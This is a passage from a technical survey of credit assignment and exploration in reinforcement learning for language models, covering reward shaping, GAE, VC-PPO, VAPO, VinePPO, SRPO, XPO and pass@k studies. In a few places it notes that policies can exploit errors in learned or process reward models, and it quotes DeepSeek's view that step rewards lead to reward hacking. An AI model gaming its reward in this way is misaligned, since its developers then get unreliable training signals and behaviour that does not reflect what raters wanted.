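After shaping, the return from each token onward is the original return minus a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token. Shaping can therefore reduce the noise of the gradient without changing its average. In RTO, the DPO model acts much like a critic trained before PPO began. When PPO relies partly on its own critic, the token rewards also provide an estimate of each advantage while that critic is still inaccurate. RLOO and GRPO gain nothing from this kind of shaping if they add up the token rewards and give every token the total, because shaping does not change the differences between the totals of responses to the same prompt.

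A denser reward can speed up learning when responses are long, samples are few or the critic's value estimates are poor. It adds no information about what the raters wanted, since it comes from the same comparisons. If raters prefer confidently worded mistakes, dense rewards derived from their choices help the policy learn those mistakes faster.

### Token rewards from an existing reward model

An ordinary reward model can also supply token rewards. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives more of the final reward to tokens with higher attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculation of the score. The method needs no extra labels. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance and instead uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory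 and divide the score among segments of text according to how much each adds to the others.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, used SHAP and LIME, two methods that mask parts of the text to estimate how much each token affects the score. They learned how to weight these estimates over 25 short training runs, using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for compute-intensive experiments. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

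| Source of the token rewards | Model trained on HH | Model trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None: score at the last token | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| LIME | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 51.0 | 59.6 |

Adding attention to SHAP and LIME made the results worse. The search could have given attention a weight of zero, so it evidently did not find the best weights. One win rate in the paper has a margin of error of about four points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Koo and colleagues did not expect token scores alone to lead to a better final policy, but they saw higher rewards early in training and a much lower error in the critic's predictions.

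They describe this redistribution as potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy. The best policy does stay the same as long as the token rewards in each response add up to its original score. But a potential depends only on the text so far, while attention weights and SHAP scores depend on the finished response. A later token can therefore change the reward of an earlier one, and PPO doesn't account for this because it credits each token only with the rewards from that point on. For example, if the first half of a response receives 90% of the score, the tokens in the second half split the remaining 10%, even if the last sentence made the answer correct.

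Human labels for individual passages, by contrast, add information. *SCAR* cites earlier work in which annotators marked spans of text, and rewards based on those labels worked better than rewards based on judgements of whole responses.

### What labels for each step are worth

Process supervision labels every reasoning step, while outcome supervision labels only the result. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), process supervision of a legal analysis requires a label for each of 12 reasoning steps, but outcome supervision requires a label only for the final verdict. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the extra labels can be less useful than researchers had commonly assumed.

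The learner has a fixed set of episodes with only the total reward of each. It fits step rewards that add up to these totals, then uses them to train a policy. Errors in the step rewards can cancel within the recorded episodes. For example, the learner may overrate an opening by 5 and underrate its usual ending by 5. A new policy could combine the overrated opening with a different ending, and the errors might then no longer cancel.

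States that the data reach by several routes limit this danger. If two openings lead to the same state and two endings follow it, all four combinations have to add up correctly. The errors of the two openings must then be almost equal, and so must those of the two endings. With high probability, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

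where $n$ is the number of episodes, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state–action pair more often than the data do. Outcome labels may thus require more data than step labels, but the difference grows only polynomially with the number of steps $H$. For comparisons, the bound has an extra factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model, under which choices between very unequal items carry little information.

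This result is useful when different trajectories can reach the same state, which does not happen in the token-level view of text because each state contains its whole history. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ then essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to choose each of 200 tokens, that ratio is about 190 million. Step labels face the same coverage problem, so the theorem does not favour them. But its guarantee is of little use for language models, which have to generalise between similar texts, because the ratio does not account for that generalisation. The result applies better to robots, which can reach the same posture in many ways.

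Jia and colleagues also proved that any policy's advantage function can safely serve as a step reward, while its Q-function can lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 at the first step and another gives 0.9 at the third. If Q-values serve as the rewards, the first route receives 1, 0 and 0. The second receives 0.9 at all three steps, because each Q-value includes the reward still to come, so the worse route gets the higher total, 2.7. Advantages avoid this double counting because they subtract the value of the current state. Methods that train reasoning models on estimated chances of success may therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

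These results concern fixed datasets. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that learners that collect their own episodes can need exponentially more of them with outcome feedback than with step feedback.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many episodes a fixed dataset needs when only outcomes are labeled. Coming within ε of the best return takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step labels. Their hardest case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. The extra factor of $H$ therefore comes from combining many rewards into one number, not from unknown transitions. For pairwise preferences, they proved an upper bound with the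 same leading dependence on $H$, apart from constants that depend on the comparison model.

Learning can take many more episodes if step rewards do not add up (assumption 1). Ren and Xie consider tasks that, like a proof, succeed only if every step succeeds. With 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner may need at least 262,144 episodes to get within one eighth of the best success rate, even though the data cover every individual action well. Placing a response's whole score on the last token always makes it fit the additive form, but that token's reward then depends on everything written before it, so good coverage of individual tokens is no longer enough.

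## Credit assignment in long reasoning, 2024–2026

In the first preference experiments with GPT-2, summaries had at most 75 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical response lengths of about 500 tokens for preference training and school mathematics, and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for reasoning models solving hard competition problems. The reward still arrives once, at the end. If a 20,000-token solution fails because of one wrong sign, GRPO makes all 20,000 tokens less likely.

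Nearly all the evidence on long responses comes from training on verifiable rewards, mostly for correct answers in mathematics. The findings about how a single final score reaches earlier tokens also apply to preference training, which has the same structure. The evidence is a weaker guide to how much a model trained on preferences would gain from better credit assignment. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that a reward model gives graded scores, for example between −4 and 4, whereas a check typically gives 0 or 1, so informative responses can be rare with checks. More precise credit could also help a policy exploit the errors of a learned reward model, which is a smaller danger with automatic checks.

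### Generalised advantage estimation over long responses

PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) developed it for simulated robots that learned to run and to stand up. It adds up the critic's one-step errors, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

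At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. A lower λ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate, and collecting more samples does not remove that bias.

For a response of $T$ tokens with no discounting and a single reward $R$ at the end, the formula becomes

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t).$$

The usual setting is λ = 0.95. In a 500-token response, the reward's weight at the first token is then $0.95^{499}$, or about $10^{-11}$. The critic's predictions get the remaining weight, 95% of it on the next 60 tokens. The first token therefore gets credit for a correct answer only if the critic has already learned that such openings tend to succeed.

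Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the λ setting to robotics and Atari, where rewards accumulate over an episode and make returns noisy. A language model's response has only one final score. Developers of language models had set the discount factor to 1 but kept a λ that works much like a second discount. The 2015 paper shows that GAE is the return discounted by γλ, computed from rewards shaped by the critic. The estimator therefore still applied Assumption 3, that later reward counts for less, even though developers had removed it from the objective.

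### Repairing the critic: VC-PPO and VAPO

Yuan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on competition problems with ordinary PPO. The model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell as soon as training started. They found two causes, both in the critic.

One problem was the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predicted values rise as the response continues, so almost every token appears to improve the response. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens received more of this false credit, and they blame it for the shorter responses.

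The other cause was that the reward decayed in the critic's training targets. PPO normally also uses λ = 0.95 to compute these targets. An early token's target therefore consists almost entirely of the critic's other predictions, so errors can persist.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

1. Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy stays fixed and generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their actual returns.
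2. During training, the critic learns with λ = 1, while the policy's advantages keep a λ below 1.

The table shows accuracy on AIME problems with contexts of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | not used | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. The last row of the table matters most for credit assignment. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, and the result was worse than GRPO's. At λ = 0.99, the result was much better, even though almost none of the final reward reaches the start of a response thousands of tokens long, so the pretrained critic must have predicted something useful about unfinished solutions.

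Other experiments favoured λ = 1. Ahmadian and colleagues got their highest rewards at this setting on short dialogue replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. The conflicting results are compatible if the critics differed in quality, since a λ below 1 helps only when the critic's predictions are good enough. With λ below 1, errors in those predictions can bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue that using a separately trained critic adds no bias, but their formula still contains the critic's predictions in that case.

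VAPO, from the same team at ByteDance, builds on both repairs and adjusts λ to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.96 for 500 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000 tokens. The next table shows the fraction of the final reward that reaches the first token.

| λ | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
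| VAPO's formula | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

VAPO's formula extends the estimate's horizon from a fixed 20 tokens to about 5% of the response. Credit therefore passes through fewer of the critic's predictions on its way back to the opening. The final reward still hardly reaches the opening directly, so credit there depends mostly on the critic.

Yue and colleagues also removed each of VAPO's seven changes to PPO in turn and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

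| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight per token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
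| Full VAPO | 60 |
| DAPO, no critic | 50 |

The three largest drops in VAPO's score came from removing its changes to the critic or to λ. But its ten-point lead over DAPO cannot be credited to the critic alone, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which added about six points.

### VinePPO: measuring values by sampling

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested whether PPO's critic can tell good reasoning steps from bad ones. They took unfinished solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and sampled five possible next steps for each. To find the true value of a step, they had the model complete the solution from that step 256 times and counted the correct answers. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five steps about one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

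The usual diagnostic, explained variance, had not revealed the problem. It measures how much of the variation in value a critic predicts, and the critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A critic can score well by recognising which problems are easy, even if it cannot compare two steps of the same solution. The critics' errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect this is because early steps resemble the training data, while later steps vary too much for the critics to generalise.

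According to DeepSeek's report, longer reasoning could make it even harder to predict the final reward from a partial response, because a model that checks its work may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

VinePPO replaces the critic with new samples. At the start of each reasoning step, it feeds the text so far back into the model, generates $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

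$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. All the tokens in a step share its advantage, and the policy is not trained on the continuations. One continuation is enough for an unbiased estimate, and using more makes the estimate less noisy. Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used nine.

Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps, and VinePPO samples nine continuations from each earlier point.

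| Text so far | Correct continuations | Value | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | |
| After step 1 | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | +0.56 |
| After step 3 | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| After step 4 (correct answer) | finished | 1 | +0.33 |

The four advantages add up to 0.67, the reward minus the value of the problem. A method that gives every token the same credit, with a baseline of 0.33, would assign 0.67 to each of the four steps, including the third, which made success less likely.

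An example from the paper asks for $g(4)$, given $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$. The model set $x$ to 4 instead of solving $f(x)=4$, and that step received an advantage of −0.6. In another example, two harmless lines of algebra received −0.3 and +0.4. With nine continuations and a success rate near one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, so advantages of this size can be noise.

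### Results and costs on GSM8K and MATH

The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and two datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH. It also generalized better, with higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

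PPO was a fairly strong comparison, since the researchers tuned its settings and used the same ones for VinePPO. They also searched over λ for PPO and found that 1 worked best, which is consistent with the critic being useful only as a baseline.

| On MATH | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per update, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average time per update, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
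| Reduction in updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

For the smaller model, the average times imply a time saving closer to a factor of 1.9 than 3.0. VinePPO also needs no memory for a critic, which took 112 gigabytes for the larger model. In a comparison of one, three and nine continuations, nine gave the best accuracy and the fastest progress in total time.

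These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. Applying VinePPO unchanged to the longest reasoning would take a great deal of computation. If steps stay the same length, the number of extra tokens sampled grows with the square of the response length, because there are more starting points and each continuation is longer. With nine continuations per step, a 1,000-token response of ten steps requires about 45,000 extra tokens, and a 20,000-token response of 200 steps requires about 18 million.

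Kazemnejad and colleagues connect their result to assumption 4, that policies in control tasks start out nearly random. An untrained policy gains most from seeing many more situations, so computing power used to perfect each update is largely wasted. A pretrained model is already competent, so working out exactly what to change is more worthwhile.

### Going back to an earlier state

VinePPO depends on being able to return to any point in a response, which is easy in text because an earlier state is just a shorter piece of text. The idea came from control, where a "vine" variant of TRPO sampled several continuations from the same state in 2015, but few environments allowed this. Gym resets a task only to its initial state, and the 2017 work on robots did not assume that resets to other states were possible.

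Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use this to sample again only where a solution went wrong. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers a problem in numbered steps until one of its answers is wrong.
2. The same model reads the failed solution and names the first wrong step.
3. It keeps the text before that step and writes four new endings.
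4. The algorithm compares the rewards of the four endings with one another and updates only the tokens in the endings.

Training also uses four ordinary responses to the same problem. The new endings share everything up to the reset, so differences in their rewards can only come from what follows it.

A theorem shows why the choice of reset point can matter. A state is improvable if some action would raise the expected return by at least a fixed amount. If only 10% of the states the policy visits are improvable, an algorithm that can recognise them needs a hundredth as many samples for one update as one that cannot, and its guaranteed improvement is about five times as large. The sample count excludes the less demanding checks needed to find improvable states, and the theorem assumes that these checks are always right.

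In practice, resets often come too late to remove the error. Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge where the failed programs of a 7-billion-parameter model first went wrong. About half of the model's resets went back to that point or earlier, and the rest kept the error. At least one of the four new endings was correct for 28.7% of the resets that removed the error and 16.3% of those that kept it.

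On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SRPO reached GRPO's pass rates two to three times faster and ended with a higher one. Resetting to a random step did no better than GRPO, so the gain came from choosing the right step to reset to. Training and evaluation used the same problems but different unit tests.

The results on general reasoning are harder to interpret. Training with SRPO on 400 olympiad problems gave the best scores on seven of ten benchmarks for one model and six for another. On the olympiad benchmark, however, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 26.0% before training, 25.5% after SRPO and 25.0% after GRPO. The largest gains were on subjects such as physics, where the score rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. Better credit assignment for mathematical steps does not obviously explain this pattern.

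Samanta and colleagues leave open the case of rewards that cannot be checked automatically. A reward model could score alternative endings to a chat reply, but a reply that raters dislike may have no first wrong step. Samanta and colleagues mention an earlier RLHF method, DR-PO, that resets to states from preference data, but it does this to explore more widely, not to assign credit.

### Re-fed text and the model's exact state

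A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key–value cache as it writes. Feeding the text back in recomputes these results. In exact arithmetic, the recomputed results match the stored ones because a token's results never depend on later tokens. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) derives from this that a saved cache and re-fed text lead to the same continuation if the model always picks the most likely token and the software is deterministic.

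Ordinary software rounds differently depending on how it groups computations. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided between two options. For each token, Matteson compared the success of continuations from the chosen option with that of continuations from the alternative, twice from the saved cache and then from re-fed text.

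In the main test, the sign of the credit estimate (positive, negative or zero) differed in 33.8% of cases between the saved cache and the re-fed text, and in 15.1% of cases between the two runs from the same cache. Across all settings with standard software, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Most changes were to or from zero, and on average they cancelled out. Software that always rounds the same way removed all the disagreement.

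Small errors should have little effect on methods that average many estimates, as VinePPO does. They have more effect on methods that use a threshold to select a few decisive tokens, because they change which tokens are selected. SRPO has the model read the solution to choose a reset point, so this selection problem does not apply to it directly. When a model uses tools, it may change a website or a file, and neither loading a saved cache nor re-feeding the text reverses that change.

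### Process reward models

A process reward model is a network that scores each reasoning step. Its training labels can come from people or from the success rate of sampled continuations, which is the quantity VinePPO estimates. Once trained, the model scores a step in a single forward pass, which takes much less compute than sampling nine continuations.

Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tried reward models that score individual reasoning steps, then gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model complicates the whole training process.

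A process reward model's step scores are part of the reward, so the policy is rewarded for steps that the model scores too highly, even if they do not lead to a correct answer. A critic used as a baseline does not carry this risk at λ = 1, where its errors make the gradient noisier but do not change the objective.

DeepSeek still used learned rewards to train R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no automatic check. These rewards came from models fitted to ranked responses. The models score each response as a whole, so nobody has to decide where its steps begin and end.

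### Why equal credit works so well

GRPO became the most common choice for reasoning models, although it usually gives every token in a response the same credit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists open attempts to reproduce R1, most of which used GRPO with a reward for accuracy and often one for format. DeepSeek's case for GRPO is practical. PPO could nearly match it, but only after tuning λ and training a second large network.

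Equal credit also becomes more accurate as the number of samples grows. If a step raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, solutions that contain it succeed more often, so on average it gets positive credit. The outcome of a single response has a standard deviation of up to 50 percentage points. Averaging over three similar responses reduces this noise to about the size of a 30-point effect, while a one-point effect requires about 2,500 responses. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their solutions had little or no effect on the chance of success and a few had a large one. Equal credit works fairly well in this case, because the decisive steps can be detected with few samples and the errors on the others tend to cancel.

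GRPO outperformed PPO in early comparisons partly because PPO was run with a poor default setting. Yue and colleagues cite ORZ, which trained PPO with λ = 1 and got results comparable to those of methods without a critic, as expected when the critic is only a baseline. The clear gains over GRPO came from critics pretrained on the policy's own responses, from direct sampling and, on programming problems, from well-chosen resets. Each method's developers reported these gains themselves, and the experiments do not compare the three approaches on the same model and budget.

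## Exploration from a pretrained model, 2024–2026

An agent that starts at random may never meet a reward, as happened to the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge. A language model does not start near random (assumption 4), because pretraining has already given sensible answers a usable probability. How much this helps depends on the task. If a good response has probability $p$ under the starting model, the chance of seeing at least one in $k$ samples is

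$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 64 samples and $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 47%. With $p=0.000001$, it is 0.0064%, or about one prompt in 15,600. On a task with the lower $p$, the language model has little advantage over the untrained Atari agent.

### When every sample fails

GRPO compares the responses to a prompt with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the policy learns nothing from a prompt if every response fails. Every reward is 0, so the group's average and every advantage are 0, and so is the sum of advantages times gradients. The advantages are also 0 if every response is correct, and the same holds for RLOO.

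Preference training rarely has this problem because a reward model's graded scores almost never tie, so the policy can move towards the least bad reply. With verifiable rewards, a policy can also learn from failures if the algorithm scores them −1 and doesn't subtract the group average, but it learns only what to avoid.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem with verifiable rewards and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model received a star-shaped graph as a list of connections and had to name the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, it never succeeded. They tried four methods:

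- Dr. GRPO, as the plain baseline
- VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step by sampling continuations
- a method that rewards steps which raise a second model's chance of success
- a method that trains for at least one success in several attempts

All four stayed at zero, though they solved a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, on which the model started with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO failed because its formula makes every value estimate zero if no continuation ever succeeds. The second model could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, depending on the version, so at least half of the steps received a non-zero advantage. The policy still learned nothing and often filled its output with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the second model was too unlike the policy for its successes to be a useful guide.

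Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Other easy graphs did not help. The model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer when the extra graphs had only two branches, and to look the answer up in the list when the branches had only two nodes. Easy examples therefore help only if solving them requires the same skill as the hard task.

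Supervised training can also provide the first successes. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to apply four string operations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on composed tasks brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half the token budget.

### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

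Most training explores passively, by sampling from the current policy and hoping that something good turns up. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can fail with preference rewards too. They considered online DPO, which samples two responses from the current policy, has a rater compare them, retrains and repeats. Their counterexample has one prompt and only two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. For small β, online DPO can go through

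$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds without coming within 1/8 of the best penalised reward. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 comparisons to choose between two responses.

Their own method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{XPO}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model. Minimising the new term makes the reference model's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for responses that the reference model seldom produces. The DPO term limits this shift, because the policy must still predict the raters' choices.

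The term is a form of optimism, a standard exploration principle in which an agent acts on the most favourable view its data allow. The agent then either earns a high reward or learns that the view was wrong. Optimism connects to DPO through the identity behind DPO's loss, in which the value of a prompt equals the reward of any response minus β times that response's log-ratio.

Suppose a familiar response has a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. If the policy makes it $e^5$ times less likely than the reference model does, the implied value of the prompt is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. The policy therefore behaves as if there are better responses that nobody has compared yet.

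As in the token-level derivation of DPO, the identity holds for each response only if transitions are deterministic. Xie and colleagues prove their guarantee for any problem with a random starting state and deterministic transitions, even if the transitions are unknown, and doubt that the DPO objective suits random transitions without further changes. Because text generation has deterministic transitions, deliberate exploration is easier to implement there than in control generally, where comparable forms of optimism are computationally intractable. The XPO loss is still non-convex, so training is not guaranteed to find its minimum.

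XPO's theoretical bound on the number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the candidate policies, whether or not the reference model covers them. In the two-response example, this measure of coverage is at most 2. The bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards because of the Bradley–Terry model.

The experiments are less conclusive. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for three rounds with XPO, using a preference model in place of human raters, scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard. With the same procedure but no bonus, it scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that rerunning training with a different random seed can change such scores by three or four points, more than either difference.

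### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish two costs that XPO's guarantee does not separate: the number of responses that someone has to score, and the number that the computer has to generate. Their analysis uses numerical rewards, which may come from a person or an automatic check, and the main algorithm extends to preferences. The central quantity is the coverage coefficient of the base model, which is also the reference model here:

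$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is roughly the number of samples it takes to find a near-optimal response by chance. A learner can succeed with few scores even if the coefficient is huge, as XPO does. But Foster and colleagues prove that it must generate at least on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ responses, unless it has a large share of all possible responses scored. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, similar to a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

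The coefficient can never exceed $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward, because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy moves from the starting model. With a range of 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. A response that starts at one in a million can reach at most about 2%, so a strong penalty keeps some good responses rare however well the algorithm explores.

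Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches the lower limit on generation up to polynomial factors. It draws many responses from the base model and requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already seen, so it uses extra computation in place of extra labels. It fits a reward to the scores, then generates further responses and accepts or rejects them according to that reward. According to another of their theorems, algorithms that add bonuses to the training loss, as XPO does, cannot match SpannerSampling within a reasonable running time if they explore only with the policies they train.

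Exploring token by token can reduce the amount of exploration needed much further. Suppose the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose each of 20 tokens. The coefficient for the whole response is $2^{20}$, about a million, but the coefficient for each token is 2. Foster and colleagues show that if the optimal values have a simple linear form, the exploration needed by a learner that can return to an unfinished response may depend on the token-level coefficient instead. As in the maze example, treating the whole response as one choice ignores structure that would make the search easier.

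### The pass@k evidence

If a base model must already assign some probability to good responses, reinforcement learning may only make them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the VAPO team, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The measure relies on an automatic check, and all the evidence in the resulting dispute comes from training with verifiable rewards, so none of it directly shows how preference training affects the range of responses a model can produce.

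They found that trained models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition-level test problems.

| GRPO training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

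Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for most of them. This suggests that its successes after many attempts were not mostly lucky guesses. The base model also succeeded after many attempts in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, a model distilled from a stronger one beat its base model at every $k$.

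Their explanation is that pretraining both makes exploration possible and limits it. Agents for Atari and Go can start from scratch and keep improving, but a search through possible texts is feasible only because pretraining concentrates it on familiar kinds of answer. A response that differs greatly from these is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training keeps pushing the policy back towards what it could already do.

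### Longer training and combined skills

Other results from 2025 were more favourable to reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters solved logic puzzles that their base models could not. On AIME, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter models crossed, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the 32-billion-parameter trained model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. Logic puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code, so models have more to learn about them during reinforcement learning.

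*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training could give a model new abilities by making it more reliable at sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, which it then combines. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on single steps raises each to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on programming tasks about moving objects solved 60–70% of unseen combinations of the skills it had practised, but almost none of the tasks that required a qualitatively new idea.

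Evidence on longer training is mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The same paper examined 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always picking the most likely token, got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In the GRPO runs of Yue and colleagues, longer training further reduced the share of problems the model could solve when allowed many samples. Sampling more responses per prompt during training may be a better use of computation. In the simulations of *BroRL* (2025), sampling enough responses stopped correct answers from losing probability, and Yue and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they increased the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32.

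### Gains hidden by losses

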